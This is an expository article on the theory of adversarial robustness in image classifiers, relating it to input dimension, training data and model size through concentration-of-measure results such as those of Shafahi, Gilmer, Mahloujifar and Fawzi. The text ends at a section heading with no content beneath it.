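# Adversarial Robustness and Its Theoretical Links to Dimension, Data and Model Size

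## What does it mean to tie adversarial robustness to dimension, data and model size?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. A classifier is a rule that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Most work on the subject concerns neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training algorithm sets using labelled examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make networks mislabel images, and they named the altered images adversarial examples.

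One of their networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, whose greyscale images have 784 pixels each. Adversarial changes of about 0.065 per pixel (as a root mean square, on a scale where black and white differ by 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, more than four times as large, caused errors on only 4.3% of them.

Theorists have tried to tie this weakness to the input dimension d (for an image, the number of pixels times the number of colour channels), the number n of training examples, and the number p of model parameters. Theorems about d, n and p are mostly answers to different questions, though they often look like rival explanations of the same fact.

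A classifier f assigns the label f(x) to an input x whose true label is c(x). An adversary may replace x with x′ = x + δ, where the change δ has size at most ε, the perturbation budget. The standard error of f is the probability that f(x) ≠ c(x) for a newly drawn x. Its robust error is the probability that some x′ within the budget has f(x′) ≠ c(x). *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines both quantities this way. They are equal at ε = 0, and robust error never falls as ε grows. A classifier can be stable and still have high robust error. For example, one that labels every input "cat" gives the same answer under any perturbation, but its robust error is ½ on an even mix of cats and dogs.

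The gap between standard error and robust error can be very large even for a simple model. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST and got a standard error of 1.6%. When they let every pixel change by up to 0.25, the error was 99%. The worst change to a linear classifier's input has an exact formula, so the 99% figure is the robust error, whereas for a deep network it would only be the success rate of one attack.

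### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Robust error as defined above compares the label of the perturbed input with the true label of the original. Other comparisons are possible, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what f(x′) has to differ from:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The label moves, whether or not it was right to begin with.
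- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The perturbed input gets a label other than the original's true one.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The perturbed input gets a label that is wrong for the perturbed input itself.

The three coincide if f labels the original inputs correctly and no change within the budget alters the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both conditions nearly hold for accurate image classifiers and small budgets. Experimenters rarely use the error-region version because they usually have no true labels for perturbed points (*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, 2019).

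Outside those conditions, the same classifier can look robust under the prediction-change definition and fragile under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs made of random bits, where the true label is 1 exactly when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true list has 4 bits, and a learned classifier uses a list of 100 that includes those 4. In a random input, about 50 of the 100 bits are 0, so changing the prediction takes about 50 flips. Making the classifier wrong takes only about 2, because setting the 4 true bits to 1 makes the true label 1 while the prediction stays 0.

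The choice of definition matters most for a perfect classifier. When f = c, the error-region definition allows no adversarial examples at any budget, while the other two allow them wherever two classes lie within ε of each other. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) counts a perturbed point as adversarial when its label differs from the class the original came from, so its theorems also cover perfect classifiers. As a result, some of the adversarial examples in these theorems may be inputs whose true label has changed.

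### What a budget means as d grows

The budget also depends on how one measures the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate.

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 lets the adversary change every coordinate by up to 0.01, however many there are. With d coordinates, the Euclidean length of that change can reach 0.01 × √d, which is 0.28 for an MNIST digit and 3.88 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph (d = 150,528). An ℓ2 budget of 1, spread evenly, allows a change of 0.036 per coordinate on the digit and 0.0026 on the photograph. The change to the photograph is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.0039). The adversary could instead use the whole ℓ2 budget to change one coordinate from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

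A fixed ε can be more or less restrictive depending on the dimension. Shafahi and colleagues observe that when coordinates run from 0 to 1, the greatest ℓ2 distance between two images is √d, and they regard an ℓ2 budget that grows like √d as reasonable. In ℓ∞ the greatest distance is always 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) likewise scales the ℓ2 budget as √d times the ℓ∞ budget to keep the change per pixel constant. As images get larger, the changes allowed by a constant ℓ2 budget become fainter, while those allowed by a budget of order √d stay about equally visible. Two theorems on dimension may therefore disagree only because their budgets scale differently with d.

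### How small changes add up

Suppose a classifier labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its d coordinates, where every weight is +1 or −1. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change each coordinate by at most ε. It can raise the sum by εd by adding ε to every coordinate with weight +1 and subtracting ε from every coordinate with weight −1. If it instead adds or subtracts ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total change in the sum has mean zero and standard deviation ε√d. The worst change is therefore larger than a typical random one by a factor of √d, which is 28 for d = 784 and about 388 for d = 150,528.

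A random perturbation will almost never point in the worst direction. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, randomly choosing the sign of each pixel change in an MNIST digit produces even half of the maximum effect with probability below 10⁻⁴². A classifier can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a small, well-chosen change.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered this arithmetic as the main reason neural networks are vulnerable. It needs at least one correction because, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out, weights do not stay at ±1 as the input dimension d grows. Standard practice starts them at a typical size of 1/√d to keep scores on a stable scale. The worst change then moves the score by about ε√d and a random one by about ε. Both effects grow more slowly with d than they would with weights of ±1, but the worst change still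 moves the score about √d times as much as a random one.

The linear picture's fit to real networks is more contested. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces exactly how networks behave along straight lines from an input. It reports more bends in adversarial directions than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that the linear term predicts most of the damage. Both findings could be true, since a function can bend often and still rise steadily. It seems safest to treat the example as a fact about sums in high dimension and leave open how much of a trained network's behaviour it explains.

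### Lipschitz constants, safe radii and adversarial training

In the linear example, the weights determine how fast the score can change. For a general score function F, this limit is the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair of inputs. With two classes, and the sign of F(x) as the label, the adversary has to move the score by at least |F(x)| to flip the label. A change of size r moves the score by at most Lr, so no change smaller than |F(x)|/L can succeed. This quantity is called the safe radius. For more than two classes, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) replaces |F(x)| with the margin between the highest score and the runner-up, and in ℓ2 divides it by L√2.

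The linear score has L = √d in ℓ2 and L = d in ℓ∞, so a digit with a score of 28 has a safe radius of 1 in ℓ2 and about 0.036 in ℓ∞.

The safe radius guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same throughout the ball, so a classifier that is wrong at x is wrong everywhere in it. The radius depends on the ratio of the score margin to L. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both by ten and changes no label, so L is uninformative about robustness until the scale of the scores is fixed. A large L also doesn't prove that a classifier is vulnerable. L is the steepest slope anywhere, possibly far from any realistic input, so the true distance to the decision boundary may be much greater than the safe radius.

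L is also hard to compute for deep networks. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but it is often too loose for the resulting radius to be useful. Designers avoid this by building every layer with a constant of at most 1 and keeping the bound tight. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. The networks raised certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at ε = 1. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that are labelled correctly and have a safe radius of at least ε.

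Adversarial training trains the network on inputs that an attack has perturbed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as the min–max problem of choosing the parameters that minimise the average, over the data, of the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. The loss measures how badly the network does on an example. For each example, an inner loop changes the input in small steps that raise the loss and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed region, a procedure known as projected gradient descent. An outer step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed input. An earlier one-step version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on adversarial MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random ±ε noise left it at 86.2%, roughly as expected from the linear example. But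 the inner loop can miss the worst change. Brau and colleagues explain that training then minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the loss may still be high under a better attack even when this bound is low.

### Four separate questions

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four mutually exclusive explanations for a network's high robust error: no robust classifier exists, identifying one takes too much data, the data suffice but the computation is intractable, or no one has found the right algorithm yet. Adding model size, which is not on the list, and combining the last two explanations gives questions of existence, learnability, expressibility and training.

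For a fixed data source and perturbation budget, let R* be the lowest robust error of any classifier, Rₚ the lowest that a given network architecture can reach with p parameters, and R_train the robust error of such a network after training. Then R* ≤ Rₚ ≤ R_train. If R* is high, the other two must be high as well, but they can also be high when R* is low.

**Existence** concerns R*. The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues apply to every way of dividing the input space among the labels, provided that no class has too high a probability density. Their proofs use concentration of measure, the tendency of many high-dimensional distributions to place almost all their probability close to any set that holds half of it. Neither n nor p appears in the theorems, so where the density assumption holds, more data and larger models cannot overcome the limits they establish. The only way to avoid those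 limits is to show that real data violate the assumption. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) studies a computational version of the question, constructing tasks for which robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently.

**Learnability** concerns how many examples an algorithm needs to find a robust classifier when it does not know which of many possible distributions produced the data. Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound on this number for two overlapping Gaussian clouds. A robust classifier exists for this data, and one example is enough for low standard error, but at a constant ℓ∞ budget every algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d to reach low robust error. The bound holds for models of any size. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn prove an upper bound. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, on the order of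 log N examples are enough to identify it, though the search may take exponential time.

**Expressibility** is about what p parameters can represent. The main theorem is the law of robustness. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that fitting n noisy data points in d dimensions below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant L of at least order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. The paper also constructs a smooth function that fits all n labels, which takes n(d + 1) parameters to specify. The law applies to every function in the model class, so better optimisation cannot remove the bound. However, a large L does not by itself imply that there are adversarial examples near the data.

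**Training** concerns R_train, where theory has least to offer. Goodfellow and colleagues note that, by the universal approximation theorem, a network with enough hidden units can represent functions that resist adversarial changes, but the theorem does not show that any training algorithm will find one. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, cites a theorem of Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić under which any procedure for training a network of fixed architecture must allow for cases of inaccuracy or instability. Most of the remaining evidence comes from experiments, which can underestimate robust error. Researchers usually estimate it by running an attack, which can only find some of the adversarial examples, so the true figure may be higher.

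## Why would high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Several theorems give lower bounds on R*, the robust error of the best possible classifier, using only the geometry of the input space. They make different assumptions about the data and define adversarial examples differently, but all rely on concentration of measure, which is easiest to see on a sphere.

### Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator

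The points at distance 1 from the origin in d dimensions form a sphere. Suppose we colour the half whose first coordinate is zero or less. The ε-expansion of this half is the set of all points on the sphere within ε of it, measured along the surface. With ε = 0.1, the expansion covers 55% of the sphere when d = 3 (an ordinary globe), about 84% when d = 100, and more than 99.9% when d = 1,000.

This happens because the squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1. Each square averages 1/d, so a single coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.032 at d = 1,000. A point more than 0.1 above the equator has a first coordinate over three times that size. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses bounds from the mathematician Jiří Matoušek that put the share of such points between 0.03% and 0.10%. The choice of the first coordinate is arbitrary, so the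 same holds for any other equator.

A classifier's regions need not look anything like half-spheres. The isoperimetric inequality, which Paul Lévy proved for the sphere, deals with this: among all sets that cover at least half the sphere, a half-sphere grows least under expansion. Any such set, however ragged or scattered, therefore has an ε-expansion that covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d−1)ε²/2)

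of the sphere. The formula is a convenient underestimate. For ε = 0.1 it gives 62% at d = 100 and 99.6% at d = 1,000.

### The same fact for smooth functions

Concentration also applies to functions. Suppose F is a function on the sphere with Lipschitz constant L and median M. The points where F ≤ M cover at least half the sphere, and F can rise by at most t within a distance of t/L. So F exceeds M + t on at most a fraction √(π/8)·exp(−(d−1)t²/(2L²)) of the sphere, and by the same argument, the same bound holds for the fraction where F is below M − t. For a fixed L, F is therefore close to M on most of the sphere when d is large.

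The argument also works in reverse, from functions to sets. Let A be a set that covers at least half the sphere, and let F(x) be the distance from x to A. F has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a median of 0, so if F is rarely far from its median, few points are far from A.

Bubeck and Sellke state the property for general distributions and use the mean in place of the median. A distribution satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if, for every bounded F with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

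P(|F(x) − mean of F| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

Typical deviations are then about L√(c/d). The constant c stays bounded as d grows for a Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate, and for uniform distributions on a sphere or cube of diameter 1. Adding a small independent random vector to the Gaussian preserves the property. Bubeck and Sellke use this form to bound model size, but it also limits the safe radius |F(x)|/L.

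Suppose a score function F with Lipschitz constant L is at least 1 on half of the inputs and at most −1 on the other half. Whatever the mean of F is, the scores on one of those halves all differ from it by at least 1. Isoperimetry then requires ½ ≤ 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)), so L is at least about 0.6√(d/c). The safe radius that L guarantees for an input with a score of 1 is 1/L, which is at most about 1.7√(c/d), or 0.05 for c = 1 and d = 1,000. A large L does not prove that the classifier is vulnerable, though, so one has to examine the regions assigned to each class.

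### The sphere theorem, step by step

Shafahi and colleagues apply the expansion bound to a classifier's regions. Each class has its own probability density on the sphere, and its peak density V is the highest value of that density relative to the uniform density. A class spread evenly over half the sphere has V = 2. The classifier f can be any rule that assigns each point one label. They then consider a class c to which f assigns at most half the sphere. At most one class can fail this condition, because two disjoint regions cannot both cover more than half.

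1. Let R be the region that f labels c. The rest of the sphere covers at least half of it.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of the rest covers at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(d−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
3. A point of class c is safe only if f labels it c and gives the same label to everything within ε. Safe points therefore lie outside that expansion, and they cover at most √(π/8)·exp(−(d−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
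4. Class c puts at most V times as much probability on any set as the uniform distribution does. A random member of the class is therefore safe with probability at most V·√(π/8)·exp(−(d−1)ε²/2).
5. In all other cases, f either mislabels the point or gives a different label to some point within ε of it. The probability of this is at least 1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(d−1)ε²/2).

For V = 2 and ε = 0.1, the last expression is 1 − 2 × 0.627 × 0.610, or about 24%, at d = 100. At d = 1,000, the exponential falls to 0.0068 and the bound rises to 99.2%. The bound is loose at d = 100. If the class fills a half-sphere and f assigns the class label to exactly that half-sphere, about 68% of the class's points lie within 0.1 of the boundary.

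With two equally common classes, f could assign most of the sphere to one class, which would protect that class's points from adversarial perturbations. The theorem then guarantees an overall robust error of only 49.6%, half of 99.2%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%, so in this example, at d = 1,000, no classifier can do noticeably better than that.

The budget needed to make nearly all of a class unsafe shrinks like 1/√d. For V = 2, a budget of 3.1/√(d−1) is enough to make 99% of the class unsafe. If d is the number of coordinates in a 224 × 224 colour photograph, that budget is 0.008 on a sphere of radius 1. The theorem is stated for distance along the surface, but it also holds for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, because the straight-line distance and the largest coordinate change are never greater than the distance along the surface.

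A more tightly packed class has a larger V, which weakens the bound. At d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees nothing once V exceeds about 236. At d = 10,000 and the same ε, that threshold rises to about 8 × 10²¹.

### The cube, where pixels live

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, where no single shape always grows least when expanded, as the half-sphere does among sets covering half the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues therefore start from a result about Gaussian space. Under a standard Gaussian distribution, half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut, grow least among sets of equal probability. So if a set has probability Φ(a), its ε-expansion has probability at least Φ(a + ε), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

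Applying Φ to every coordinate of a Gaussian vector produces a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so two Gaussian points at distance √(2π)·ε end up within ε of each other in the cube. A set that fills at least half the cube must therefore expand to at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of it. The remaining steps are the same as on the sphere. With V now the peak density in the cube, a random point of a class that f gives at most half the cube is mislabelled or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another label with probability at least

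1 − V · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The theorem as Shafahi and colleagues print it has 2πε² in the exponent, but their own lemma gives πε², which is the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use.)

The formula no longer contains the dimension d, so at a fixed ε the bound does not tighten as images get larger. We can see why by splitting the cube in half according to whether a point's coordinates add up to more than d/2. The sum typically deviates from d/2 by an amount of order √d, and a point's distance to the cut is that deviation divided by √d, so the typical distance is about 0.29 in any dimension.

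The apparent disagreement with the sphere theorem comes from the choice of scale. On a sphere of radius 1, the coordinates shrink as d grows. Enlarging the sphere to radius √d keeps their typical size at 1, and the budget of 3.1/√(d−1) then becomes about 3.1 at every d.

Dimension comes back in when the ℓ2 budget grows like √d, which keeps the change per pixel constant. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make the dependence explicit by writing ε² = γd, where γ is the mean squared change per coordinate. The exponent becomes −πγd, and the bound approaches certainty as d grows if V stays bounded. For V = 2 the guaranteed share of unsafe points is:

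| Input | d | ε = 1 | ε = 0.01 × √d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 98.6% | 11% |
| 32 × 32 colour image | 3,072 | 98.6% | 78% |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 98.6% | above 99.99% |

The last column allows a typical change of 0.01 per coordinate at every size, which is about 2.5 brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

The same formula applies to ℓ∞ budgets, but it is weak there because ε has to stay well below 1 whatever d is. At ε = 0.1 the simplified formula gives a negative number, and the sharper Φ version guarantees only that a set filling half the cube expands to fill 59.9% of it. A classifier that checks only whether one coordinate exceeds ½ shows that this guarantee is almost the best possible. A change of 0.1 per coordinate can cross that threshold only from values between 0.4 and 0.6, so 80% of each class is safe whatever d is. Such a classifier is accurate only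 if a single pixel determines the class.

The ℓ∞ guarantee is stronger when there are many classes, because f must assign at least one of them a small region. If f assigns a class 1/1,000 of the cube, and the class evenly fills a region of that size (V = 1,000), the sharper version guarantees that at least 58% of the class's points are unsafe at ε = 0.1. With two classes that each fill half the cube, it guarantees at least 20%.

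Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for sparse changes, where the adversary can alter at most k coordinates but can set them to any allowed value. The guaranteed unsafe share is then 1 − 2V·exp(−k²/d). For V = 2, it reaches 99% at k = 2.45√d, which is 69 of the 784 coordinates of an MNIST digit (9%) but only 950 of the photograph's 150,528 (0.6%).

### A small set of errors lies near almost every input

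A different argument starts from the classifier's mistakes, so it never counts an input as adversarial merely because its true label has changed. If f misclassifies some inputs, concentration of measure can imply that almost every other input is close to one of them.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), analyzed this question for two concentric spheres. Points in one class are distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1, and points in the other uniformly on a sphere of radius 1.3. A point that moves along the inner sphere keeps its true class, so any misclassification along the way is a real error.

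Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that f mislabels. Among all sets that cover a share μ of the sphere, a round cap around a pole is the farthest from a random point on average. Each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so this cap begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√d above the equator. Since most points are near the equator, the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of this height, wherever the errors are.

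At d = 500, an error rate of 1% gives an average distance of about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. Robustness can therefore improve in this setting only if the error rate falls dramatically.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks at d = 500, using three architectures and training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. The measured distances were close to the cap value for all 60 networks, including an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. One smaller network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

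The theorem does not apply to a classifier with exactly zero error, and one of the networks trained on this dataset reached zero error. It had quadratic units, so its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and with unlimited training data all of them ended up in the range that separates the spheres perfectly. When the same network was trained on only a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range. It still made no mistakes on 20 million random points, so the difference between the two networks could not have been detected with an ordinary accuracy test.

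*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to any concentrated distribution. It uses the concentration function α(b), which is the largest probability that can lie outside the b-expansion of a set with probability at least ½. The proof expands the error set E twice.

Suppose the standard error of f is greater than α(b₁). Then the b₁-expansion of E has probability above ½. Otherwise, the points outside it would have probability at least ½, and their own b₁-expansion would miss at most α(b₁). Since E has probability greater than α(b₁), that expansion would contain some point of E. One of the outside points would then be within b₁ of E, which is a contradiction. Expanding the b₁-expansion of E by a further b₂ therefore leaves at most α(b₂) uncovered, so with a budget of b₁ + b₂, the robust error under the error-region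 definition is at least 1 − α(b₂).

The budget needed depends on how fast α falls. In a normal Lévy family, α(b) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²d) for constants k₁ and k₂, so b₁ and b₂ are both of order 1/√d. On the unit sphere at d = 1,000, a budget of 0.18 is enough to raise a standard error of 1% to a robust error of at least 99%. The exact cap calculation gives a budget of about 0.15, so the bound from the more general proof is only slightly looser here.

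Other normal Lévy families include Gaussian distributions, the solid cube and ball, and, when distance is the share of coordinates that differ, every distribution with independent coordinates. For independent coordinates, raising the error from 1% to 99% requires changing at most about 3.03√d coordinates, or 85 out of 784. This number grows like √d because it counts coordinates, but as a share of all d coordinates it shrinks like 1/√d. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) adds bounds for further families, including curved surfaces with positive Ricci curvature, and recovers the concentric-spheres result as a special case.

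The argument holds even when the standard error is small. In a normal Lévy family, the required perturbation budget still tends to zero as the dimension d grows, unless the classifier is perfect or its error rate falls exponentially with d. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) state the general result that robust error is at least the minimum probability of a set's ε-expansion, taken over all sets whose probability equals the standard error. They then try to measure that minimum for real images.

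### Images as a smooth function of noise

The cube theorem gives no useful bound if images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, because their density there is infinite. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) avoids densities in pixel space by assuming that each image is x = g(z), where z is a list of k independent standard normal numbers and g is a generator, such as a neural network that turns noise into pictures. The generator has to be smooth. In the simplest case it has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving z by a distance r moves the image by at most Lr.

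The classifier divides the images into labelled regions, and through g it also divides the space of z. Take one of those regions. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum probability for the points in it that lie within ε/L of a different label. Adding up these minimums over all the labels, and then using the smoothness of g to return to image space, bounds the share of images whose label changes under a perturbation of at most ε. If no label covers more than half of the images, this share is at least

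1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ε²/(2L²)).

A budget of 2L is therefore enough for 83% of images. Its size relative to a typical image depends on k, not the number of pixels. Scaling the images so that their average length matches that of z gives typical images a length of about √k. With L = 1, a budget of 2L is 20% of that length at k = 100 and 2% at k = 10,000.

More classes make a classifier more vulnerable. With a budget of L, the sharper form of the theorem guarantees that the label can be changed for 68% of images with two equally common classes and 89% with ten. Vulnerability also depends on the shape of the class regions. The bound for two classes is exact when a flat cut divides the space of z and g stretches distances by exactly the amount allowed, so flat cuts are the most robust. With k = 100, a move of 0.05 in z can change the label of only 4% of points if the cut is flat and central, but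 at least 99.4% if the labels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard.

The perturbed image in this theorem is itself an output of g, so adversarial examples are not always strange images that the data source would never produce. Fawzi and colleagues also show that allowing perturbations outside the range of g need not make the limit on robustness much stricter. From any classifier, one can build a new one that first replaces its input with the nearest generated image. By the triangle inequality, an arbitrary perturbation that fools the new classifier must be at least half as large as the smallest one that fools the original while staying within the range of g.

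Two further results extend the theorem to perturbations that fool two classifiers at once and to imperfect generators. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, the share for which a single perturbation fools both is at most 2δ below what the bound guarantees for one. If the generator is imperfect, the bound on the average perturbation increases by only the average distance between its outputs and real images under the best possible matching.

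This argument covers any change in the prediction, whether or not the new label is correct, so it applies to every way of labelling images, including a person's. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and conclude that if people really are robust to small changes, a smooth generator with a very large k cannot describe natural images. I think the argument's main weakness as an account of adversarial examples is that it applies equally to people, because the puzzle is why networks fail on changes that people don't notice.

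Trained networks were also far more fragile than the theorem guarantees. With a generator trained at k = 100 on photographs of house numbers, the theorem guarantees that a quarter of images change label within 36% of the typical image length. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure is 10%. In practice, perturbations of 1.4% were enough to fool a 101-layer network on a quarter of the house numbers, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained network on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images. Some of the gap probably comes from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. Measuring perturbations in the space of z avoids that estimate, and there the bound for house numbers was within a factor of three of the networks' measured robustness.

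### Why model size, data and training method drop out

The four results make different demands on the data and very light ones on the classifier.

| Result | Where inputs come from | What the classifier must satisfy | What counts as adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | A sphere or cube, with bounded peak density V | Gives the class at most half the space | A label other than the original's true class |
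| Gilmer and colleagues | A uniform distribution on a sphere | Makes some errors | An error on the same sphere |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Has a standard error above α(b₁) | A wrong label for the perturbed input |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth function of Gaussian noise | Gives no label to more than half the images | Any change of label |

The proofs treat a trained network only as a division of the input space into regions, and they use only the volume or probability of those regions. They don't depend on weights, layers, smoothness of the classifier or the training algorithm. The number of parameters p limits which divisions a network can represent, and the n training examples and the training method determine which one it learns. The isoperimetric inequality holds for every division, including those that no network could represent.

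More data or a larger model can still affect the error-region bounds indirectly by lowering the standard error. In the concentric spheres example, lowering the error helps only slowly unless it reaches zero. Even perfect accuracy does not help against the bounds of Shafahi and colleagues or of Fawzi and colleagues.

The theorems show that a nearby input with another label exists, but an attacker still has to find it, and Shafahi and colleagues note that this could be computationally hard. They also consider a classifier that can answer "don't know". Its labelled regions could be small and far apart, but an adversary could still do damage by pushing ordinary images into the unlabelled space.

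The theorems also stop guaranteeing adversarial examples if the data break their assumptions, for instance because a class has a very high peak density. This doesn't show that a robust classifier exists. For the cube at d = 150,528 with a budget of 0.01 × √d, or 3.88, the bound guarantees nothing once the peak density V reaches about 10²². A class reaches this density if it fills a slightly smaller cube, with sides of 0.9997. Shrinking every coordinate by 0.03% moves an image by at most 0.13 in ℓ2, so nearly every point of this class is still within 3.88 of a point with another label whenever f assigns the class at most half of the full cube.

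## Do real images meet the conditions of the inevitability proofs?

Most of the bounds on R* also apply to human labelling, so if natural images met the theorems' conditions, small, well-chosen changes would alter what people see in most images. But people keep recognising objects under ℓ2 perturbations that defeat networks. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) start from this objection in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, and suspect that natural images do not meet the conditions.

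Another possible reply is that people may be less robust than they seem, since no one can compute the worst perturbation for a person as an attack does for a network. Pal and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversarial images fooled people who had little time to look. Still, it is hard to see how a change too faint to notice could mislead someone with plenty of time.

The budgets in the theorems may also be larger than they sound. The generator theorem's budget for CIFAR-10 was 10% of the typical image length, and a well-chosen change of that size might alter what a 32 × 32 picture really shows.

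The error-region theorems apply only to classifiers that make mistakes. If the true label is whatever people generally say, people as a group make no mistakes, but an individual does, for instance by confusing a 6 with a badly written 5. Pal and colleagues take the apparent robustness of such imperfect observers as a sign that these theorems are too pessimistic about real images. Deciding which reply is right requires measurements of actual datasets.

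### Enlarging an image only rescales the limit

Shafahi and colleagues use enlarged MNIST digits to check whether dimension matters by itself. They replace each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension d by b². Suppose that, for every classifier of the original digits, a random image from some class has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least p. They prove that the same holds for every classifier of the enlarged digits within distance bε, and vice versa.

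For the first direction, any classifier of enlarged digits becomes a classifier of ordinary 28 × 28 digits if each input is enlarged first, so an adversary with budget ε can fool this combined classifier with probability at least p. Enlarging copies each pixel's change b² times, which multiplies the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation by b. The enlarged attack therefore fools the original classifier with a budget of bε.

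For the converse, any classifier of ordinary digits can be applied to the enlarged images by first averaging each block back into one pixel. Averaging turns a change of length bε into one of length at most ε. Any attack within bε on the combined classifier therefore gives an attack within ε on the original one.

Enlarging also multiplies the image's length by b, so the limit stays the same as a proportion of that length. In ℓ∞ the limit stays the same, because neither copying nor averaging pixels increases the largest change to any pixel. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the peak density rising just fast enough to cancel the effect of dimension. Strictly, the enlarged digits lie on a 784-dimensional slice of a larger cube, where their density is infinite, so the resampling argument is the sounder explanation.

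In the experiments, ordinary training produced networks that were easier to fool on larger images of digits. The theoretical limit on robustness had not worsened, so the training was responsible. After adversarial training, the range of perturbation sizes that the networks could withstand doubled when the images grew from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts for the limit.

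Shafahi and colleagues then compared MNIST at 56 × 56 pixels, which has 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Both have ten classes, but networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this difference more to image complexity than to dimension. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are strongly correlated, so each class occupies little volume and has a high peak density, which weakens the cube bound. CIFAR-10 photographs vary more, which should lower the peak density and strengthen the bound.

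The two datasets have nearly the same dimension, so dimension can't explain the difference between them. The experiment provides weaker evidence that peak density explains it, because Shafahi and colleagues did not measure the peak density of either dataset. Their curves also describe trained networks, so CIFAR-10 could just be harder to train on.

### Pairing images from two classes

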